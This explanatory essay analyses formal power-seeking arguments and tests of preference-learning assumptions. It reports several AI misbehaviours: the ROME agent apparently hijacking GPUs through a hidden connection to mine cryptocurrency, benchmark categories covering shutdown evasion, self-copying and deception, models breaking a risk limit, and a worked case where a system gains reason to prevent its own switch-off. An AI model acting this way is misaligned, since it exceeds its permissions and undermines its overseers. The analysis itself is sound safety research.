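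A system may have a reason to gather resources even if it isn't rewarded for having them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known formal argument for this. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state has a reward, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible discounted total reward.

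Let V*(s) be that highest total starting from state s, and R(s) the reward of s itself. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over a range of possible reward functions.

This measures how well an optimal agent could do from s if its goal were still unknown. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can also move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

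The main results concern which actions are optimal. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two states, A and B. In the room it can stay in either state or move between them. The agent is far-sighted enough that only the state where it finally stays matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to the three states:

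| Shutdown | A | B | Where an optimal agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Shutdown |

Avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six cases. If the room had 99 such states, all with different rewards, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99 per cent of cases.

The theorems generalise this count to any reward function, counting over every way of reassigning its values to the states. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with some states swapped, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. "Most reward functions" therefore means most rearrangements of the same values, not most of the rewards that designers actually write.

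The agent avoids shutdown because its best state is probably a state other than shutdown. This argument does not depend on non-satiation. The rewards in the table go no higher than 2, and the definition of POWER assumes that rewards are bounded.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the rearrangements aren't equally likely in practice.

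The theorems cover only optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their goal. These include any procedure whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Even so, the prediction applies to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

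### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that rearranging an agent's values is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. Someone might assign a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one, because upbringing and moral learning don't produce values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making the person more likely to commit a crime.

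Thorstad also considers what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best of the 12 states is in Dreamland in 83 per cent of rearrangements, so most reward functions now favour going there. If this predicts what an agent will do, designers have an easy fix. But if a sophisticated agent would regard Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

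This is a serious problem for any forecast based on the count alone. But Thorstad's more optimistic claim, that capable language models understand too much about morality to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm, has weaker support. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked, said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An agent's answer to an explicit question may not show what it does when given only a target. In the portfolio test by Ling and colleagues, two models that refused to break the risk limit on request almost always broke it when given only a target for returns.

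A resource can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, yet few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

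To test the idea more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are more options, or several decisions in a row, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its desires unchanged, and acts that allow more choices later.

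The third bias is closest to Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose Sia sees five prizes one at a time and must either take the current one, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has an 80 per cent chance of passing up the first.

Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival. A bias towards options that leave more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that predictions about real systems require evidence about their desires and the decisions they face.

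*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. The paper measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation expands the set in every direction, the agent chooses it with near certainty, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Money, energy and computing power may come close to expanding the set this way, though Tarsney admits that treating them as if they do involves "quite a bit of idealization".

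Most real options don't include one another, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts the choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the best expected utilities are:

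| Agent's view of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Make one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three good, one bad | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One good, three bad | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the power to prevent a disaster, while the other prefers the power to pursue its one good outcome. Knowing that an agent "seeks power" isn't enough to tell which kind of power it will choose.

Tarsney argues that the prediction becomes more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other situation. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless getting it requires a large sacrifice or the agent already expects to do well without it. In a world of many competing agents, though, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so the argument is much less predictive. Tarsney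 also notes that more power for one agent needn't mean less for others; for example, if friends ordering a pizza all defer to one another, each has absolute power over the toppings.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's strongest results concern situations that add options and take none away, while Gallow asks what an agent would do when it has to give something up to get them. Neither shows that actual systems have random goals. A preference learner's reward isn't random, because its designer chose the attributes and the shape. If that reward rises without limit as more money is saved, we can see without counting possible goals that the system has a reason to acquire money.

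### What a ceiling changes

Tarsney's results still apply under the natural remedy of capping the reward, because his utilities all lie between 0 and 1. In the table above, the easily pleased agent regards three of the four outcomes as perfect and still values the power to rule out the fourth.

As a more concrete example, suppose a system gets a reward of 10 for completing a task and can never get more. It has k backups and succeeds unless all of them fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is 10 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ).

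| Backups | Expected reward | Gain from the last backup | Net value if each costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.09 | 8.49 |
| 4 | 9.999 | 0.009 | 7.999 |

If backups carry no penalty, another one always helps, because the expected reward never quite reaches 10. With a penalty of 0.5 per backup, the system stops at two, since a third would add only 0.09. With a penalty of 0.05, it stops at three.

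The ceiling still makes a large difference. Suppose there were no ceiling and every working machine added 10 to the reward. Each new machine would then add 9 in expectation, and at a price of 0.5 the system would keep buying for as long as machines were available. With the ceiling, each backup is worth a tenth of the one before, so the system soon stops buying even if the price is small.

But the system will ignore any loss that the reward leaves out, such as the loss to other people whose computers it uses for backups. A capped reward therefore still needs a penalty for side effects.

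The calculation also assumes that backups fail independently. Suppose something also has a 1 per cent chance of disabling all of them at once. With two backups, the expected reward is then 9.80. A third would add 0.09, while removing the shared cause of failure would add 0.10, so the system now has slightly more reason to protect itself than to gather more machines. If the shared cause is someone switching the system off, the system has a reason to prevent that, even though its reward has a ceiling.

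All of this assumes a system that responds correctly to its reward, which real systems may not do. The language models in *BioBlue* sometimes pushed a variable far above its target even though they lost points for it.

### What language models have done

One way to look for such behaviour is to give a model a scenario and examine its answer. The benchmark InstrumentalEval does this with 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None of these is resource acquisition itself, though hacking and self-copying come close.

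Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then went through direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. At 16 points during training, another language model scored OLMo's answers for signs of instrumental goals.

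| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of RLVR | 46.1% |
| Step 800 of RLVR | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental behaviour also fell between the imitation stage and the end of training, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or working code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

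The percentages are imprecise. With 76 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the final model runs from 5 to 20 per cent. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak and 88 per cent at the end. Some prompts also invite the behaviour, such as a question about how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The models only wrote text, so a high score shows that a model described or proposed such behaviour, not that it would carry it out.

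The results provide even less evidence about non-satiation. A reward for a correct answer has a natural ceiling, because an answer can't be more than correct. This ceiling is consistent with the low final rate, but the rate also rose during the first 200 steps of the same stage. To isolate the effect of a ceiling, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with capped and uncapped rewards, which Alparslan and colleagues did not do.

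In another case, an agent did take computing resources that nobody had given it. In *Let It Flow*, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system for training agents to work over many steps in real computing environments, and ROME, an agent they built with it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the Alibaba-affiliated team found ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, which set off internal security alarms. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside server and diverted processors from its own training to the mining. The researchers first thought the activity was an ordinary security breach, then traced it to the model.

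This is stronger evidence than an answer to a hypothetical question, because the agent acted on real machines. The developers regard the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while reinforcement learning optimised it. They therefore attribute it to training, but not specifically to the reward. Cryptocurrency would help ROME earn reward only if the agent could spend it on something that improved its score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it could. Mining may even have hindered training by taking processors away from it. The agent might instead have tried commands more or less at random, or reproduced a pattern from text about mining.

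This evidence therefore doesn't establish a link between the case and a non-satiation assumption. Establishing one would require records showing that runs with mining earned more reward than similar runs without it, and a test of whether the mining stopped when the developers capped that reward.

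## Testing the assumptions with questions

By using some queries as tests, a designer can catch many false assumptions before a system acts on them. It makes sense to test monotonicity first, because one reliable answer can contradict it. Testing additivity requires choices between gambles or several answers that conflict, and finding a satiation point requires answers about many amounts.

### Asking about dominance pairs

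Suppose a user prefers the dominated plan in 5 per cent of dominance pairs. The probability that n random pairs include no violation is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 pairs this is 0.048, so 59 questions give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, however many attributes there are. By the same calculation, a user who picks the dominant plan 59 times out of 59 could still violate monotonicity in almost 5 per cent of pairs.

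The share of violations depends on how the assistant draws the pairs. Suppose the user who dislikes an overfull plate has portion contributions of 0, 2, 3 and 1, and each step up on any other attribute adds 1 point. This user prefers the dominated plan in only 1,280 of the meal planner's 98,976 dominance pairs, because in many of the others, improvements elsewhere in the plan outweigh the overfull plate. Pairs that differ by one step on one attribute have no such compensation, so the assistant finds the problem sooner by asking about those.

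| How the assistant picks pairs | Share that violate monotonicity | Questions for a 95% chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Any dominance pair at random | 1.3% | 231 |
| Random pairs that differ by one step on one attribute | 6.7% | 44 |
| One pair for each of the 15 steps | 1 in 15 | 15 at most |

Fifteen questions are enough here only because the user dislikes large portions whatever else is in the plan. If the user disliked them only when protein was also high, a test that kept protein low would miss the dislike, so the designer should vary the other attributes. The designer should also compare levels that are close together. Comparing portion levels 1 and 4 would not reveal the dislike, because this user prefers an overfull plate to a nearly empty one.

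### Separating violations from slips

A user may pick the dominated plan by accident. If a user slips on 10 per cent of questions and truly prefers the dominated plan in 5 per cent of pairs, they will choose it in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14 per cent of pairs, and only about a third of those choices will reflect a true preference. Repeating the question after some unrelated ones helps, because users rarely slip twice on the same question.

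| Result | Probability that the preference is real |
|---|---|
| Dominated plan chosen once out of once | 32% |
| Twice out of twice | 81% |
| Three times out of three | 97% |

The designer can estimate the slip rate by repeating questions. A user with a 10 per cent slip rate gives two different answers to a repeated question 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18 per cent of the time, whichever plan they prefer. If 18 per cent of answers change, the designer can infer a 10 per cent slip rate, and then use the 14 per cent of dominated choices to infer a 5 per cent rate of real violations. Because of slips, the assistant needs 73 pairs instead of 59, plus about ten repeats, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that the user confirms when asked again.

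This calculation assumes that a slip is equally likely in both directions. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum dropped that assumption by using two error rates for each question, and had 220 people answer every question four times. Birnbaum also describes an earlier experiment with 22 people, in which two participants chose the dominated gamble in all 60 tests. They were almost perfectly consistent on 720 other questions, so these choices can't have been slips. They probably didn't want less money either. The dominated gamble always had less variable prizes, and Birnbaum suspected that these two people had got used to looking for the "safe" option. Repeating a question helps identify slips, but to tell whether a systematic choice reflects a preference or a habit, the designer has to change the question, for example by making the safe option the better one.

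Repetition can also change the answers. Many undergraduates prefer a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and a 10 per cent chance of $12 to one with a 90 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 5 per cent chance of $12. The second gamble dominates the first because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount. *Risky decision making* found that such violations of dominance became much rarer over time. A user who picks the dominated option early and the better one later may therefore have learned something in between, rather than made a mistake on one of the questions.

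Health researchers already use dominance pairs, but mostly to check whether people understand a survey and are paying attention. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 studies from 2015 and found such a test in 28. Researchers excluded some participants after the test in 46 per cent of those 28. Tervonen and colleagues object that people who fail may differ from the rest, for instance in how well they understand health information or numbers, so excluding them can bias the results. Exclusion is even worse for a designer who wants to test monotonicity, because it removes the people who might contradict the assumption.

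Some failures are also expected. If the fitted utilities of two options differ by 2 points, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 12 per cent of people will choose the worse one. Tervonen and colleagues compared such predictions with the results of 14 tests. The failure rate was lower than predicted in seven tests, about as predicted in five, and higher in two. The highest rate was 21 per cent, in a test where neither option was really dominant. A participant may also infer something that the question leaves out, such as better care from a higher price, and so not see the option as dominated. That person fails the test without being careless, and the designer needs to add the missing attribute.

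### How few questions a test can need

Testing for monotonicity can take far fewer questions than learning what a user wants. Computer scientists have worked out how the number of test questions grows for yes/no rules like those Hansel's method learns, where each of n attributes is low or high and the user accepts or rejects each plan.

A tester only has to detect rules that are far from monotone, because it can't be expected to find one odd label among billions. A rule is ε-far from monotone if every monotone rule disagrees with it on at least a share ε of the plans. For example, suppose a user accepts exactly the plans with small portions. The plans form pairs that differ only in portion size, and making the rule monotone means changing at least one label in each pair, so the rule is 1/2-far. A tester must accept any monotone rule and reject any ε-far rule, each with probability at least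 2/3. It may accept or reject any other rule.

The best known tester needs about √n questions for n attributes, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε. Going from 100 attributes to 10,000 makes the test only about ten times as long. By comparison, learning the whole rule with Hansel's method could take 2 × 10²⁹ questions for 100 attributes. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that little improvement on the √n tester is possible. For any c > 0, there is a value of ε for which every tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) questions, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The previous lower bound was about n^(1/3).

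The proof relies on monotone and non-monotone rules that are hard to tell apart. In a simpler version from earlier work, the plans fall into a huge number of small regions, and in each region one secret attribute decides the answer. Raising that attribute turns a rejection into an acceptance if the rule is monotone, and an acceptance into a rejection if it isn't. A tester can tell the two kinds of rule apart only by asking about two plans in the same region that differ on the secret attribute. A tester that changes many more than √n attributes at once will probably leave the region, so trying all n attributes seems to take about √n questions.

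In that version, a tester could finish after about n^(1/4) questions by first finding many attributes that don't affect which region a plan is in, then changing those in bulk. Chen and colleagues nest the regions many levels deep, which removes almost all of this strategy's advantage.

The theorem describes how the number of questions grows with the number of attributes, so it is of little use to a designer with five yes/no attributes, who could ask about all 32 plans. A rule that passes the test may still be far from monotone, because the tester can miss such a rule with a probability of up to 1/3. Repeating the test can reduce this probability. If the tester rejects only after finding a violation, three independent runs reduce it to at most 1/27.

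More seriously, a rule that is close to monotone can still violate monotonicity at the very plan an assistant would choose. Suppose there are ten attributes, each high or low, and the user accepts every plan with at least five high, except the plan with all ten high. Changing one label out of 1,024 would make this rule monotone, so a test for rules that are at least 5 per cent away from monotone will almost certainly pass it. But an assistant that assumes monotonicity and optimises will choose the plan with all ten high, which the user rejects. The designer should therefore ask about extreme plans directly, in addition to any random test.

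### Choosing between two coin tosses

Braziunas and Boutilier define additivity as indifference between gambles that give each attribute the same chances, so the assistant can test it directly by offering a choice between two coin tosses. One toss gives "both high" or "both low", and the other gives "first high, second low" or "first low, second high". The difference between their expected utilities is half the interaction between the two attributes. The table applies this test to the earlier examples, using the Bradley–Terry model for the choice.

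| Attributes | Interaction | Expected utility of "both or neither" | Expected utility of "one or the other" | Chance of choosing "both or neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right shoe | 10 | 5 | 0 | 99% |
| Health and wealth | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Any additive pair | 0 | equal | equal | 50% |
| Coffee and tea | −6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5% |

The direction of the choice shows whether the two attributes are complements or substitutes. A weak interaction is harder to detect, because one answer isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent person from one who picks "both or neither" 73 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, would take about 35 answers. Adding a small sum of money to the gamble the user rejected, and raising it until the user switches, is usually better. Almost any bonus is enough for an additive person,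 and for anyone else the amount measures the interaction.

A complete test for the meal planner would take 5,760 comparisons, because five attributes form 10 pairs, each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of neighbouring steps, and the other three attributes have 64 settings. Testing each pair only at its lowest and highest levels, with the other attributes fixed, reduces this to ten. But an interaction at small portions may then cancel out an opposite one at large portions, and the designer won't see an interaction that appears only at other settings of the fixed attributes.

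As with health and wealth, a user can fail the test even when a sum ranks all sure outcomes correctly. Suppose each high attribute is worth 2 points and the user's utility is the square root of the total. Having both is then worth 2, one 1.41, and neither 0. The user prefers "one or the other", worth 1.41, to "both or neither", worth 1, because it avoids the risk of getting nothing.

### Testing a ranking without gambles

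When outcomes are certain, the simplest check is whether a trade-off between two attributes depends on the levels of the others, which additivity rules out. The assistant asks the user to choose between a larger portion and more protein, with variety, money and time the same for both options, then asks again with those three at different levels. If the user reliably switches, no sum of separate scores for each attribute can represent the user's ranking.

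With only two attributes there is nothing else to vary, but a test called double cancellation still works. Suppose the user makes two choices, where each pair of numbers gives a portion level and then a protein level:

- (1, 2) over (2, 1)
- (2, 3) over (3, 2)

If utility is f(portion) + g(protein), these choices mean that

f(1) + g(2) > f(2) + g(1), and f(2) + g(3) > f(3) + g(2).

Adding the two inequalities puts f(2) and g(2) on both sides. Cancelling them leaves f(1) + g(3) > f(3) + g(1), so the user must also choose (1, 3) over (3, 1).

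The following utilities fail this test:

| | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | Protein 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portion 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Portion 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Portion 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

This user makes both of the choices above, with utilities of 2 against 1 and 7 against 6, but prefers (3, 1) to (1, 3), with utilities of 4 against 3. Utility rises along every row and column, so no dominance pair would reveal a problem.

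Passing the test once is weak evidence for additivity. Only two of the eight possible patterns of three yes/no answers contradict it, so someone who answered at random would pass three times out of four. If the user's first two choices point in opposite directions, additivity permits either answer to the third question. Longer scales also need tests that combine more than two choices in the same way.

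### Looking for a peak

When the learner has ratings for many different amounts, the designer can test statistically for a satiation point. Social scientists usually fit a quadratic curve, y = ax + bx² + c, and check whether b is significantly different from zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, shows that this can give badly wrong results, because a quadratic curve always turns somewhere, even when the data don't.

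Suppose a user's enjoyment of a portion is the logarithm of its size, and the assistant has ratings for each portion from 1 to 20 spoonfuls. More is always better, but each extra spoonful adds less. The quadratic curve closest to these ratings rises to a peak at about 18 spoonfuls and then falls. More data wouldn't correct this, since the curve has to bend downwards to match the diminishing returns, and a quadratic that bends downwards has a peak. Simonsohn reports that under realistic conditions a quadratic fit can find a false peak every time, and that under other plausible conditions it misses real peaks even with unlimited data.

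Simonsohn instead proposes fitting one straight line to the low amounts and another to the high amounts. The test finds a peak if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. For the logarithmic user, the slope is 0.23 per spoonful from 1 to 10 and 0.07 from 11 to 20. Both are positive, so the test finds no peak. The lines don't have to match the shape of the curve, because each only estimates the average slope over its range. They must be allowed to have a gap between them at the breakpoint, because forcing them to join can produce false peaks.

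The difficult part is deciding where the low amounts end. Simonsohn uses a "Robin Hood" procedure, which moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In his simulations, this detected real peaks more often than the other ways of placing the dividing point. Yair Heller later found a case where the test raised a false alarm about 20 per cent of the time because ratings were noisier in one part of the range. Simonsohn then changed the test to use standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

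The test can't find a peak beyond the largest portion in the data, and it may miss one if only a few portions are larger than the peak. The designer should also run it separately for each user. Suppose one person rates small, medium and large portions 0, 3 and 3, and another rates them 3, 3 and 0. Their average ratings are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, which peak at medium even though neither person prefers medium to both other sizes.

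### What purchases can't show

All these tests require the assistant to ask the right questions. A false assumption can be impossible to detect from ordinary purchases alone, though a designer may prefer to learn from them because shops already have the records.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about a shopper who repeatedly spends a fixed budget at fixed prices. If a finite record of purchases fits any non-satiated utility function, it also fits one that is monotone and concave. A concave function has no increasing returns, and a mixture of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities. "Non-satiated" means only that some small change would always be an improvement, so the shopper can have enough of one good as long as they still want more of something else.

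To see how a satiation point disappears from the record, suppose a user's weekly utility is

soup − (lasagne − 3)².

Having more than three lasagnes makes this user worse off. With £10 to spend, lasagne at £2 and soup at £1, the user buys two lasagnes and six soups. If lasagne becomes cheaper, the user buys more of it, but never more than three as long as it costs anything, because the user won't pay for lasagnes they don't want. The purchases therefore fit a utility function that levels off at three lasagnes as well as they fit the true one. An assistant that learned this function would predict no harm from accepting five free lasagnes, which would leave the user 4 points worse off than having three.

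Interactions can disappear in the same way. One shopper's utility might be the larger of two amounts, coffee or tea, so that the smaller amount adds nothing, while another's is the sum of the two. Both spend their whole drinks budget on whichever is cheaper. Their purchases can differ only when the prices are equal, and even then the second shopper might happen to buy only one kind of drink. But a gift of five coffees and five teas is worth 5 points to the first shopper and 10 to the second. Chambers and colleagues say the problem arises because an observer sees only one basket from each trip and can't tell whether the shopper would have been equally happy with another.

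Purchases can still reveal inconsistency. Suppose lasagne costs £2 and soup £1 in one week, and a shopper spends £10 on four lasagnes and two soups. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £10 on two lasagnes and four soups. In each week the other basket would have cost only £8, so a non-satiated shopper must prefer each basket to the other, which is impossible. The shopper may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or had enough of everything. A designer who wants to know about satiation in one good has to ask about amounts that are free, or offer a direct choice between the two baskets.

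### Questions the learner never asks

A designer can also hide violations of monotonicity by filtering the options. Before asking the Amsterdam traffic experts any questions, Zintgraf and colleagues removed 181 of the 256 signal settings because other settings dominated them. None of the remaining 75 dominated another, so no answer could have contradicted monotonicity.

The filter does no harm if the assumption is true. But suppose an expert wanted a moderate queue on a side road, to stop too many cars from reaching a busy junction at once. The filter might have removed the best setting, and the expert could not have found out. A simple precaution is to put some dominated settings back and ask the expert to compare each with one that dominates it. If the expert preferred the dominated setting in 5 per cent of such pairs, 20 questions would give the designer a 64 per cent chance of finding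 at least one violation. That is about as many questions as each expert answered when comparing settings in pairs.

The mathematics of a query method can have the same effect as a filter. In the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, the squared levels of each outcome in the algorithm's questions added up to 1, so no outcome dominated another. With two attributes, the answers can then fail to reveal even a strong dislike. The table compares a person who dislikes the first attribute, with weights (−1, 1), and a person who is indifferent to it, with weights (0, 1).

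| Outcome | Utility with weights (−1, 1) | Utility with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both people rank these outcomes, and all others of this kind, in the same order. If they answer without mistakes, no number of questions about such outcomes can distinguish them. A single choice between (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.6) would distinguish them, because the first person clearly prefers (0, 0.6) and the other person doesn't care.

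With three or more attributes, some questions of this kind can distinguish a dislike from indifference. But the study's algorithm allowed only non-negative weights, so it could not have represented a dislike. If a person disliked an attribute, the algorithm would have had to treat their answers as errors or give the attribute a weight close to zero.

### Options seen alone or side by side

The format of a question can make a larger option seem worse, even to people who would choose it if they saw both options. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked students how much they would pay for ice cream and for dinnerware. Some saw only the larger or the smaller option, and others saw both.

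| Option | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 oz of ice cream overflowing a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 24 intact pieces of dinnerware | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| The same 24, 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones | $23.25 | $32.03 |

In each case, students who saw only one option offered more for the smaller amount, but those who saw both offered more for the larger. A version of the ice-cream study that used life-size drawings instead of numbers gave the same result. In another study, students rated a friend who gave them a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, when the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat.

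Hsee attributes this to how easy each feature is to judge. Few people know whether 8 ounces of ice cream is a lot, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. Seeing the two servings together makes the amounts easy to compare. Hsee notes that the separate prices don't strictly violate dominance, because people who saw only one option didn't know they were valuing the larger amount less. A designer therefore can't treat two separate ratings as an answer to a dominance question.

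Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the studies with 403 people. The smaller option again did better when people saw it alone, by 0.99 standard deviations for the scarf, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 for the dinnerware. In side-by-side comparisons, the larger option's advantage was weaker than in the original studies, at 0.33 for the ice cream and 0.09 for the dinnerware, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Showing people both options removes their preference for the smaller one but may not make them clearly prefer the larger one.

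It isn't obvious whether a preference learner should use side-by-side or separate answers. Hsee argues that side-by-side answers usually track objective quality better, but that separate answers may better predict how much people will enjoy what they get, because people usually experience one option at a time. For example, a critic who reads two versions of a novel may recommend the one that readers would enjoy less, because readers will see only one version.

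Side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate differences. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two experiments on this effect in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. People who compared outcomes, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, expected a larger difference in happiness than people who considered one outcome at a time. They did not exaggerate differences of kind. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed.

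For the dinnerware, the designer should use the side-by-side answer. The buyer can throw away the nine broken pieces and still have seven extra intact ones, so the low price given for the larger set on its own reflects the lack of a comparison, not the buyer's preferences. The ice cream is less clear, because someone may enjoy an overflowing cup more than a larger serving in an underfilled one. If so, the designer should add the fullness of the cup as an attribute. The larger serving then no longer dominates, because its cup is less full, and preferring the smaller one doesn't violate monotonicity.

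## Spotting a false assumption while a system optimises

An assumption can pass every test before release and still fail afterwards, because a system that optimises its reward moves towards outcomes that no question covered. Suppose the assistant measures portions in units, and its queries compared portions of 1 to 4 units. The user tended to prefer the larger portion, and each extra unit seemed to be worth 1 point. Then a wholesaler starts selling cheap catering trays, and the assistant proposes a dinner of 12 units. At least three utility functions fit the user's answers equally well:

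| Utility above 4 units | Utility at 1, 2, 3, 4 units | Utility at 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by 1 point per unit | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 11 |
| Stays level | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Falls by 1 point per unit | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −5 |

A linear reward predicts 11 points for the tray. The user's answers support 3 of these, and the other 8 come from the assumption alone. Checking the predictions against held-out answers wouldn't help, because those answers also concern portions of 1 to 4 units.

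Optimisation makes such errors more likely, because a reward that keeps rising is highest at the edge of what is possible, far from the queries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, class this as a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Their example is a reward model that favours longer answers, and they had seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

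### Attributes that leave the range of the queries

The simplest monitor records the lowest and highest level of each attribute in the queries and raises an alarm when a plan falls outside that range. In the example, it would raise the alarm at 5 units, long before the tray.

This monitor misses new combinations of familiar levels. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only the parts of a linear reward that differ between the options. Suppose that in every query one plan was higher than the other by the same number of levels on both portion size and protein, and that raising both by one level was found to be worth 2 points. Any two non-negative weights that add up to 2 fit these answers. A plan with portion 4 and protein 1 is within both ranges, but it could be anywhere from 6 points better to 6 points worse than a plan with portion 1 and protein 4. To catch this, the designer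 can check whether the difference between the two plans, (3, −3), is a weighted sum of differences that the queries covered. Those differences are all multiples of (1, 1), and no multiple of (1, 1) equals (3, −3), so the monitor should raise an alarm.

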